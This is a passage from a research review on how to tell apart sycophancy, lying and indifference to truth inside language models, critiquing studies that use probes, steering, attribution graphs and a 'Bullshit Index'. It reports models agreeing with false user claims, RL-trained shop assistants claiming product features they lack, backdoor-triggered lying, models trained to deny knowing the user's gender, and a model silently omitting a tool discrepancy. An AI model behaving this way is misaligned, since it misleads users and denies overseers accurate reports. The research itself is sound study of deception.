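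Some of this overlap may have little to do with evidence. In both of Ma and colleagues' conditions, the model has to replace its first answer, which probably uses some of the same mechanisms whatever the reason. A useful control would be to ask the model to switch to any other option, without saying which one is right.

These results show that models treat users much as they treat other sources. They don't establish that the truth signal changes, which it must do if the model is updating. A model could repeat a textbook's false claim while still representing it as false, and it would then be overriding its knowledge in favor of the textbook. There is some evidence of overriding in smaller models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found attention heads that still signal an error when a user presses for agreement.

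### Dividing sycophancy into kinds

The evidence may point in different directions because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, for example, the model might agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The main experiments used only facts that the model got right under a neutral prompt.

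They computed a direction for each behavior from average activations, as Luikham did for deception. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). They partly realigned after layer 30. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both in all layers.

The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so a direction that separates them is close to a truth signal. Finding this direction in the middle layers is evidence against updating, because if the user's claim had fully changed what the model computed as true, the two kinds should look alike. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in this dataset. Most of the sycophantic examples were therefore presumably prewritten replies, and processing a wrong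 reply may differ from producing one.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model along each direction. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by an average of about 17 points across the layers, and the other behaviors by about 1 point. They take this as evidence that the behaviors are functionally independent.

A single "agree more" control could produce the same pattern for the two kinds of agreement. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering towards agreement could only add agreement with false claims, and steering away from it could only remove agreement with true ones. A harder test on common misconceptions largely avoids this problem, because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. In that test, steering sycophantic agreement still affected it 4.5 times as much as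 the other behaviors, and steering genuine agreement affected it 2.9 times as much.

The case for separating praise from agreement is stronger, because their directions differ from the early layers onward. A developer who stops a model from flattering users therefore can't assume it will also stop agreeing with their mistakes.

Opinions raise a further question, because an opinion has no correct answer for the model to give up. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant has corrected a false claim, and in the other it has declined to take sides on an opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or holds its position. Baez and colleagues trained probes to detect giving in on one kind of conversation and tested them on both:

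| AUROC | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity of 0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Steering carried over well from one kind to the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. Gemma therefore seems to handle the two kinds in much the same way, unlike Llama.

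The probes read activations at the end of the conversation, after Llama had replied, so they may only be detecting a difference in how it words the two kinds of surrender. Baez and colleagues balanced the topic, length and phrasing of the pushback across the datasets, but acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

### Different computations or different prompts

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose three modes of sycophancy based on apparent motive: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote a character description for each mode and had Gemma-2-9B play these characters, along with a neutral one, in 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report.

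The replies were hard to tell apart. Another language model, reading only the replies, identified which of five characters had produced them 57.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The fifth character resists agreement. Probes on Gemma's activations separated the modes perfectly starting at layer 14, the earliest layer that Jain and colleagues examined. They conclude that the modes are distinct computations that produce similar text.

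This comparison with the text classifier is unfair because the probes read activations from the end of the prompt, which contained the character description, while the classifier was given only the reply. A perfect score may therefore show only that the probes detect the instruction, as with the probes trained on instructed deception.

Jain and colleagues recognized this problem and wrote 80 scenarios without character descriptions. In some, a vulnerable person sought reassurance. In others, a promotion was at stake, and in a third group, an angry person threatened retaliation. The rest were neutral. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the scenarios differ in subject by design, so a probe could succeed by detecting the subject, such as a promotion or a threat.

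Transfer between the two sets is more informative, because character descriptions and scenarios share little wording. At layer 18, probes trained on the descriptions had 35% accuracy on the new scenarios, close to the 33% expected from guessing. After Jain and colleagues removed the overall difference between the two sets of activations, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. This suggests that Gemma represents something common to, say, a conflict-averse character and a threatening situation. It could still be the general idea of conflict, which the model would need to represent to understand either text.

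If the modes were different computations, disabling the parts responsible for one should leave the others working. Jain and colleagues found that the modes mostly share attention heads. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to either of the other two modes. Disabling the most important of those 26 heads together had less than 5% of the effect of disabling their whole layer. Removing the directions that distinguish the modes changed the output less than 7% as much as removing a whole layer's activation.

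These modes therefore look more like different prompts feeding into largely shared processing. They also don't correspond to the three accounts, since a model could override its knowledge for the sake of warmth, approval or peace. To tell whether a sycophantic answer comes from updating, overriding or echoing, researchers would have to group examples by what happens to the truth signal.

### When a reasoning model commits to agreeing

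Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the step where agreement begins. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did this for four small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user shared a worry or a personal story and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten neutral attempts.

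The model's reasoning was cut off after each sentence, and the model finished it 20 times from each cut. A sentence's importance is the share of correct final answers from the cut just before it minus the share from the cut just after it. A sentence that lowers this share by at least 50 percentage points is called a *sycophantic anchor*.

In one conversation, a user whose grandmother came from a village destroyed by a tsunami suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur where tectonic plates meet. The model at first favored the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but its fifth sentence mentioned the destroyed village and favored the user's answer. The log-odds of the correct answer over the user's fell from +5.4 to −2.4, which, if these are natural logarithms, is a change from about 220 to 1 in favor to 11 to 1 against.

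In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement contained a strong anchor. Anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through a trace. By definition, at least half of the completions that start just before an anchor still reach the correct answer. So in most of the traces that ended in agreement, the outcome was settled during the reasoning and not by the prompt alone.

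The number of anchors is surprisingly high, however. Duszenko and colleagues counted 1,462 in 509 traces, but only 360 sentences that raised accuracy by as much as an anchor lowers it. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points repeatedly within a trace unless it recovers in between, so most of the recovery would have had to come in smaller steps.

Duszenko and colleagues also trained probes to detect anchors before the model had written them. Accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and rose to 73% to 78% at the anchor. They consider the first range close to chance and conclude that the prompt contains no ready-made bias. That fits Llama, at 55%, but the other three models scored 63% or more, which suggests that some bias toward agreeing is already present when reasoning begins.

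A trace could begin with overriding and end with an answer that the model by then represents as true. In the tsunami case, the model moves away from the correct answer for a reason that has no bearing on geology, which looks like overriding. But later sentences build on earlier ones, and 41% of the anchors in Llama gave plausible but false reasons for the user's answer. By the end of such an argument, the model may compute that answer as true. Testing this would require reading a truth signal after each sentence. Duszenko and colleagues tracked only the probabilities of the answers, which don't distinguish overriding from a change in what the model represents as true.

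Duszenko and colleagues suggest that agreement requires the model to suppress the correct answer, and that this leaves a trace in its activations. Sycophantic anchors were easier to distinguish from ordinary sentences than anchors for correct reasoning were, by 13.5 points in Llama and 3 to 6 points in the other models. But much of the difference is visible in the text. With a lower threshold for anchors, the activation probe beat a classifier that used only the words by 15 points in Llama, roughly tied with it in the two Qwen models, and lost to it by 9 points in Falcon-H1R. They suspect that Falcon, which isn't a pure transformer, stores the relevant information in components their probes did not read.

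## Answers that do not depend on the truth

A model that echoes its user would agree that Australia's capital is Perth as readily as it would agree that it is Sydney. The hotel's advertisement is similar, except that there is no user to agree with. In both cases the model may have learned the fact, but the fact doesn't affect the output. A single transcript can't show this, so most attempts to measure indifference collect many claims and check whether they vary with what the model believes.

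### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues turned this check into a number. For each statement, they record a belief *p* and a claim *y*. The belief is the probability the model gives to "yes" when a multiple-choice question asks whether the statement is true. The claim is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The *Bullshit Index* is then

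*index = 1 − |r|*, where *r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))*

Here *m₁* is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, *m₀* is its average belief in those it claimed were false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claimed were true.

If a model gives half the statements a 0.9 probability of being true and the other half 0.1, and reports them all honestly, then *m₁* is 0.9, *m₀* is 0.1, *s* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5. This makes *r* equal to (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1, so the index is 0. If the model reverses every claim, *r* becomes −1 and the index is still 0. The index approaches 1 only when the model's claims have little relation to its beliefs.

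### A shop assistant trained to please

The main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as a microwave with a quick-start button, and can see only the prices of three options. The model plays the assistant and also has a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario, in which the table said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it or didn't specify. They chose the cheapest product because users are happiest to hear that it has the feature, which gives the assistant a reason to say so.

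They compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant said the feature was present, said it was absent or left the question open.

| The feature in the assistant's table | Claimed, before training | Claimed, after training | Denied, before training | Denied, after training |
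|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

In one scenario, the table did not specify whether the cheapest microwave had a quick-start button. The original model pointed this out, while the trained model told the user that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

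The association between the facts in the table and the assistant's claims, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index, which Liang and colleagues computed on the original test scenarios, rose by 0.285. They also found that the model's beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so it had mostly retained the information about which products had the feature. Over 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

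Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model is "largely indifferent to the observed truth value". That is a little strong, since the model still claimed a feature 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent. Its denials were also as informative as before. If the three versions are equally common, 79% of its denials concerned features that were absent, compared with 75% before training. But only 39% of its positive claims concerned features that were present, down from 73% and close to the 33% expected if it claimed features at random.

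Llama-3-8b dates from 2024 and Llama-2-7b, which behaved similarly, from 2023. Both are older models that Liang and colleagues trained towards a single narrow goal, so the percentages don't show how often current chatbots do this.

Marketplace rewarded good news, so the reward favored the truth when the feature was present and opposed it when the feature was absent. Indifference to truth would be a poor description of this reward, whatever the trained model does internally. DeVilling describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a reward landscape in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards the truth or away from it. If that were so here, training should have left the original model's honesty about microwaves roughly as it was, but its honesty changed.

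The question that measured belief offered only "yes" and "no", so the model had to choose one even for features its table did not specify. A confident claim about such a feature is a confabulation. The original test scenarios include incomplete tables, so the index counts some cases where the model had no belief as cases where it disregarded one.

### Speakers who get the wrong score

The index can be tested on imaginary speakers whose use of the truth is known exactly. Each speaker in this table assigns a probability of 0.9 to half the statements and 0.1 to the other half.

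| Speaker | Does belief affect the claims? | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports what it believes | Yes, every one | +1 | 0 |
| Always reports the opposite | Yes, every one | −1 | 0 |
| Sincere with half its customers, lies to the other half | Yes, every one | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | No | 0 | 1 |
| Always says "true" | No | Undefined | None |

The third speaker might be an assistant that is honest with regular customers and lies to new ones. With 100 customers of each kind, it calls 100 statements "true", of which it believes 50 and disbelieves 50. Its average belief is 0.5 for these statements and also for those it calls "false", so the difference *m₁* − *m₀* is 0 and the index is 1, the same as for the coin-tosser. Computing the index separately for the two kinds of customer would give 0 for each and reveal the lying, but an experimenter has to know which groups to separate.

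The last speaker is the clearest case of indifference, but it has no score because it never says "false", which leaves no answers to average for *m₀*. If it says "false" just once in 100 statements, the index is about 0.90.

Saying "true" more often can raise the index even when every claim depends only on belief. Suppose a salesperson's estimates of the chance that a product has a feature are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and they claim the feature whenever their estimate is above 50%. Their index is 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 5% raises the index to 0.62, and lowering it to 1% raises the index to 0.83. The salesperson has become reckless, but their beliefs still determine every claim. In the controlled Marketplace scenarios, the share of replies that claimed the feature rose from 40% to 83%, so some of the rise in the index may come from a lower threshold rather than from claims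 made regardless of belief.

The index is also informative only if the model's beliefs vary. On BullshitEval, a second set of scenarios, Liang and colleagues report scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. But they scored only scenarios in which the prompt contained bad news about a product, such as an investment fund's high risks, and checked whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that accepts what its prompt says would believe nearly all these statements, which leaves almost no variation in belief for its claims to correlate with. The scoring also treats silence as a claim of "false", although an assistant that leaves out the risks hasn't denied them. The correlations printed beside these scores are ten times too large for the index's formula. For example, an index of 0.952 requires a correlation of 0.048 in size, but the printed value is −0.48, so a decimal point is probably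 misplaced.

### From many claims to one

A correlation far from 0 shows that a model's claims depend on its beliefs, or at least on something correlated with them, often enough to matter. A correlation near 0 is less conclusive. Neither result can establish whether the sentence about the quick-start button was a lie.

Marketplace allows a better comparison because each scenario exists in all three versions. After training, the model claimed the feature in all but 2.2% of the scenarios when it was present, and in 67.9% when it was absent. So in at least 65.7% of the scenarios, it claimed the feature whether the table listed it as present or absent. Before training, it did so in at most 11.8%.

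This comes close to the definition of indifference, but two different assistants could produce the same record of claims. One says yes without using the table and is indifferent to the truth. The other isn't indifferent, because it uses the table, telling the truth when the feature is present and lying when it isn't.

The figures count against a simple version of the first assistant, in which training made the model say yes automatically in a fixed share of conversations and left it unchanged in the rest. To fit the results, that share would have to be 82% when the feature was present, 80% when it was unspecified and 64% when it was absent. The yes can't be fully automatic, because listing the feature as absent in the table makes it less common.

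Some of what Liang and colleagues count as bullshit also requires attention to the truth. They found that training increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, and nearly doubled the harm it did to users' purchasing decisions. An assistant that palters has to pick out true statements and omit the one that matters, which is hard to do while ignoring the facts. But the labels are rough. A language model assigned them, and when ten people judged each reply for paltering, they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

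### Telling a model to disregard the truth

Experimenters can also try to produce indifference directly. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 210 four-option questions and told the models to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for whether something is true. As truth-tellers, all three models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so ignorance can't explain their answers in the other roles.

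| | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as liar | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Correct as "bullshitter" | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |
| Reasoning as "bullshitter", compared with as liar | About the same | About the same | 29% longer |

None of the models scored close to the 25% that picking options at random would give. Given the same instruction, Gemma was usually wrong and GPT-OSS was usually right. In all three models, bullshitting took more reasoning than telling the truth. Morales and colleagues had expected it to take the least, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out.

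This may be because the models were working out how to act the part. Qwen's written reasoning included the question of whether a bullshitter would answer correctly or just say something, and GPT-OSS's described a conflict between its role and a request to think carefully about each question. Morales and colleagues accept that the instruction did not always produce complete indifference.

An accuracy other than 25% doesn't prove that a model used the truth, though. If Gemma picked the most extravagant option, and that option was usually wrong, it would score below chance without using the correct answer. To test this, one could change a single detail of a question so that a different option becomes correct. An indifferent model should keep its choice. GPT-OSS's 76% is harder to explain without some use of the truth.

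### Calculating, inventing and working backwards

Evidence from inside a model could in principle separate the assistant that ignores its table from the one that lies about it. The best-known attempt concerns arithmetic. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced three numbers in its written working:

- **Calculated.** The model needed the square root of 0.64 and found it by taking the square root of 64.
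- **Invented.** The model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number.
- **Worked back from a hint.** The model needed the same cosine, which it would then multiply by 5, but the user mentioned having worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

The researchers told these cases apart with *attribution graphs*. An attribution graph maps the features that made one output token more or less likely on one prompt, and the earlier features that activated them. In the first case, the graph contained a path from 64 through its square root to the answer. In the second, it contained no sign of a calculation. In the third, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 divided by 5, and from there to 0.8.

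Interventions supported the graph for the hint. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's output away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the number the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's working led to whatever number the user had given, but on the square root problem the model still computed 8 and reached the correct answer, with some second-guessing.

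The cosine of 23423 is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so the value the model got by working backwards was fairly close. Someone who checked only that value might think the model had calculated it roughly.

The evidence that the model invented the number is much weaker, because it rests on the absence of a calculation from a graph that is known to be incomplete. The researchers say that the model may have done calculations their method couldn't detect, or favored certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1. The method also can't explain why the model attended to the user's hint, because it doesn't trace how attention patterns form. The researchers studied only one example of each kind, all from a single model, on prompts where they already had a clear idea of what they would find.

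"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the invented answer as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. By the definitions used so far, though, it is a confabulation, because the model had no usable knowledge of the cosine and so had no belief for its answer to ignore. The same is true of the answer based on the hint. That answer clearly depended on the user's number and not on the true cosine, but a model that can't compute the cosine has little else to go on. When the model could do the calculation, changing the hint did not change the result.

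The sentence about the calculator is a better candidate for indifference. Haiku might well answer correctly if someone asked it plainly whether it had a calculator. If so, the sentence contradicted its belief, which leaves the question of whether that belief affected what it wrote. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the number that followed, but not how it produced the claim about where the number came from.

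### Wider searches for signs of guessing

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to make and interpret. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the effort of tracing long written reasoning as a continuing obstacle, which helps explain why so few traced cases exist. Some researchers have tried to automate reading the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of a model's reasoning. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer using retrieved documents, and reports that correct answers tend to have deep, well-connected graphs while unfaithful answers have fragmented ones. A fragmented graph may be a useful warning sign, but it could mean that the model lacked the information, failed to combine it, or had it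 and didn't use it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to study hints on a much larger scale. They gave three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters thousands of multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the question's formatting. They called an answer *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option and *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway. They kept only reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

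Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted motivated answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. After the reasoning, probes separated motivated answers from aligned ones better than a language model that read the full text. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but hardly better than chance in the middle. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer.

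This is decent evidence that the activations contain traces of where an answer came from, but it is less clear what it implies about indifference. Motivated and aligned answers both match the hint, but by definition only aligned answers also match the model's own answer, the one it would give without the hint. A successful probe may therefore be detecting a conflict between the hint and the model's own answer. If so, the model still represents its own answer while generating an argument for another, which would rule out ignorance but leave both overriding and echoing possible. Alternatively, the probe might just detect hard questions, on which models switch answers more easily. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the patterns their probes rely on affect the answers.

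An answer that forms before the written reasoning can still depend on the truth. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used probes and steering to argue that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. If a model immediately recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then writes three sentences of justification, its answer depends on that fact even though the written reasoning didn't determine it.

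A case involving Claude Opus 4.6 shows how easy it is to confuse disregard for evidence with disregard for truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Anthropic gave the model a problem whose answer is 491 and a tool that wrongly returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The description of its activations indicated that it had already computed the answer and was attending to that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

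The model's answer depended on its own calculation, which was correct, so the answer was sensitive to the truth, even though the transcript alone makes the model appear indifferent to what its tool returned. The model should have mentioned that the tool's result differed from its own.

Lie detectors don't reliably identify indifference to truth. The probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues targets statements that the model believes to be false, whatever the reason for them, so the hotel's sentence about Sydney would count as a hit, but an indifferent statement that happened to be true would not. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a general deception probe flagged many harmless requests for fiction. Stories aren't presented as true, so a detector that responds to both stories and lies can't reliably separate deceit from speech that doesn't aim at truth.

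*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) comes closer to the right measurement, though it does not examine the network's internals. For each answer, it asks the model separately how defensible the answer is and how likely it is to be true. The first rating measures commitment and the second measures belief. A model whose commitment is just as high for answers it rates as unlikely to be true would be worth investigating, but lies told with conviction would produce the same ratings.

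None of this work isolates indifference to truth inside a model. That would require a fact the model knows, a claim from the model that contradicts or ignores the fact, and evidence that the model's information about the fact had no effect on the claim. The arithmetic cases don't start with a fact the model knows, and the probe studies don't show that the model's information had no effect on its claim.

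Indifference to truth may also leave no pattern in a model's activations. Kazei argues that the activations must encode the choice between answering and refusing, because the model itself makes that choice, but they need not encode whether the answer is correct. Indifference is similar because it is the absence of an influence, and a fact can have no effect on a network's output without any internal signal marking that absence.

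## What would tell the three apart, and why one honesty mechanism would be surprising

If indifference leaves no signal of its own, researchers have to identify it by what does not change the output. This requires several measurements on the same model, because each one distinguishes only some of the cases. The table lists the predictions that follow from the definitions when a model has given a false answer.

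| | Recognition signal | Truth signal | Influence of the user's view | Removing the truth signal | Supplying the correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Usually weak | Neither true nor false | Often large | No change | Corrects the answer |
| Instructed lie | Strong | Marks the answer as false | Small | False answers fall towards chance | No change |
| Sycophancy | Strong | Marks the answer as false | Decisive | As much agreement or more | Little change |
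| Indifference | Strong if the model has the fact | Marks the answer as false if the model has the fact | None, unless the model echoes the user | No change | No change |

The sycophancy row describes a model that overrides its truth signal. A model that echoes its user belongs in the last row, and one that has come to believe the user would have a truth signal that marks the claim as true.

The first three columns separate ignorance from lying and indifference to truth fairly well, with exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name but lacked the fact about the paper. An ignorant model may also follow the user as much as a sycophantic one does, and reasonably, because it has no better information.

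None of these three columns separates an instructed lie from an indifferent falsehood, so telling them apart requires an intervention. In both cases the model can recognize Australia, represent Sydney as the wrong answer and say Sydney to every user.

### A two-option example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher gives five models the same questions, each with one true and one false option, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia. The numbers in this example are invented. Each model gives the false option a score *s* and picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it picks the false option 50% of the time at a score of 0, 95% at +3 and 5% at −3.

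In the honest model, the truth signal takes 3 points off the false option. An instruction to lie reverses this effect, adding 3 points. In the sycophantic model, the truth signal still takes off 3 points, but the user's opinion adds 4. In the indifferent model, a sales pitch that happens to favor the false option adds 3 points, and the truth signal has no effect.

| Invented model | Score for the false option | False answers | After removing the truth signal | After supplying the fact |
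|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and informed | −3 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Ignorant | 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Instructed liar | +3 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Sycophantic | −3 + 4 = +1 | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| Indifferent | +3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The liar and the indifferent model start with the same share of false answers, but of the two, only the liar changes when the truth signal is removed. The sycophantic model gets worse, because only the truth signal was limiting its agreement with the user. If it had simply been echoing the user, its answers would not have depended on the truth signal and would have stayed the same.

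Pandey observed a rise of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, where silencing a few attention heads increased agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%. But the model's accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%, so those heads can't have been its only source of information about the truth.

The error rate drops to 50% only when there are two options. With ten cities to choose from, a liar that lost its truth signal and picked at random would still be wrong 90% of the time, which is hard to tell from 95%.

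What the network does when the signal is missing also matters. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes the usual way to remove a truth direction when a model makes yes/no judgments, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction. The paper predicts that this will turn "Yes" into "No" on true statements, so a missing signal may work like a signal for "false".

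If so, the honest model would answer "No" to everything and the liar "Yes" to everything. Both would be wrong half the time on an equal mix of true and false statements. A test of this kind needs both kinds of statement, because the liar would look as if it had become honest on true statements alone and would seem unaffected on false ones alone.

The result also depends on which part of the network the researcher disables. Huan and colleagues made a lying model tell the truth by turning off processing at the formatting tokens before its answer. Removing the truth signal should instead leave the model guessing. In the invented example, false answers would fall from 95% to 5% if the researcher disabled the step that reverses the truth, but only to 50% if they removed the truth signal.

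Supplying the fact is the simplest of these tests, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. If the sycophantic model is overriding what it knows, supplying the fact corrects only the errors that come from ignorance. But if the model has updated its belief based on the user's claim, it might well change back when a reference work contradicts the user, since several recent models follow a credible source more readily than they follow the user.

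### A liar with a fixed message

The instructed liar in this example is an easy case because it gives the opposite of the true answer. Many human lies don't depend on the truth in this way. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) describe Louise, who wants to sell an umbrella to a man travelling to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year. She believes the opposite, but she would have told him the same thing if she had believed it.

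They compare Louise with Jerry, who turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother, when he really wants to stay at home and watch television. If he had been eating with his mother, Jerry would have said so because it was true, whereas Louise's reason for speaking would still have been to sell an umbrella.

Stokke and Fallis tentatively propose that speakers are not guided by the truth if they would say the same thing *for the same reasons* whether or not they believed it. By this test, Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. Frankfurt also later accepted that lying and bullshitting can overlap, as when an advertiser who doesn't care about the truth happens to know that a claim is false.

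This test depends entirely on the speaker's reasons, since Louise and Jerry would each have used the same words either way. In a language model, the closest thing to a reason that researchers can examine is the computation that produces the words.

In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Cova (2024) describes a speaker who consults no belief. Bob's illness gives him very good days and very bad days, and he is so tired of people asking about it that he always answers "fine" without thinking. We can compare him with a hypothetical speaker, Ann, who has the same illness. Whenever someone asks, she notices how she feels, and on bad days she says "fine" to avoid a conversation.

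Ann and Bob are like the two shop assistants that always say yes, though only one checks its table. On bad days Ann is lying, while Bob is indifferent to the truth. Cova thinks it would be odd to call Bob's answer bullshit, and uses the case to argue against Stokke and Fallis's earlier definition of the term. But the problem of telling Bob from Ann is the same whatever we call his answer.

The test in the last section's example could not distinguish a model like Ann from the indifferent model. A model like Ann says "fine" sincerely when the truth signal is positive and as a lie when it is negative, so removing the signal changes nothing. Both models would score 95% before the removal and 95% after. Only evidence that the model used its belief can separate the two.

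Researchers could get that evidence by disabling the lying step instead of the truth signal. On bad days, Ann's "fine" depends on a step that replaces the true answer, so without that step she should say "terrible". Bob has no such step, so his answer should stay the same. In the invented numbers, a model like Ann would go from 95% false answers on bad days to 5%. The weakness of this test is that researchers would have to find the lying step using lies that vary with the truth, then assume that a fixed lie uses the same step.

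### Signs that a model consulted its belief

A model that consistently gives a false answer may also be following a trained habit. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. It was probably carrying out a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide the user's gender come closer to Ann. They say they have no information about the user's gender, which an ordinary model could say truthfully. But one of them writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then does so. Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying only if it knows that it is lying in the context where it lies. Some earlier work was less strict and counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

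The written reasoning is good but not conclusive evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained these models on complete examples that included the reasoning, so a model could have learned to write both the sentence about the user's gender and the denial without the first influencing the second.

Asking a model afterwards whether it knew its statement was false gives much weaker evidence. Shkolnikov told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained identical text, so no run could hold a secret choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov asked which option the models had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten. If the prompt had named a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Their explanations also changed to fit whichever option they had named. So when a model says it knew its earlier statement was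 false, it may be inferring this from the conversation.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for a trace of the conflict between knowing one thing and saying another. One version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly if it did. A second version learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma calls this second version a "naive liar", but by the definitions used here it would be in honest error.

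Nyoma then measured how much of the activity could not be summarized by its eight strongest patterns. The measure, called residual rank, is

*residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)*

where each singular value gives the strength of one pattern in the activations. A higher value means that the activity is more complicated. In the smallest GPT-2 it was 0.165 when the triggered model lied and 0.077 when the naive liar gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma concludes that the difference comes from the conflict with what the model knows.

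The trigger is a more likely explanation than Nyoma allows. It makes the prompt longer, and residual rank rises with length. The triggered model's *honest* answers, which came without the trigger, scored 0.076, almost the same as the naive liar's. So the measure was high with the trigger and low without it, whatever the model knew. Nyoma later matched the lengths in an experiment on a different model, and the difference between lies and honest answers remained, but that experiment had no naive liar. The missing control is a model that answers correctly when it sees the trigger.

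Another approach is to ask whether the speaker is trying to make anyone believe the statement. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a game in which a weak defender pretends to be strong so that an enemy won't attack. The defender counts as intending to prevent the attack if it would be honest were the enemy's decision fixed in advance. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

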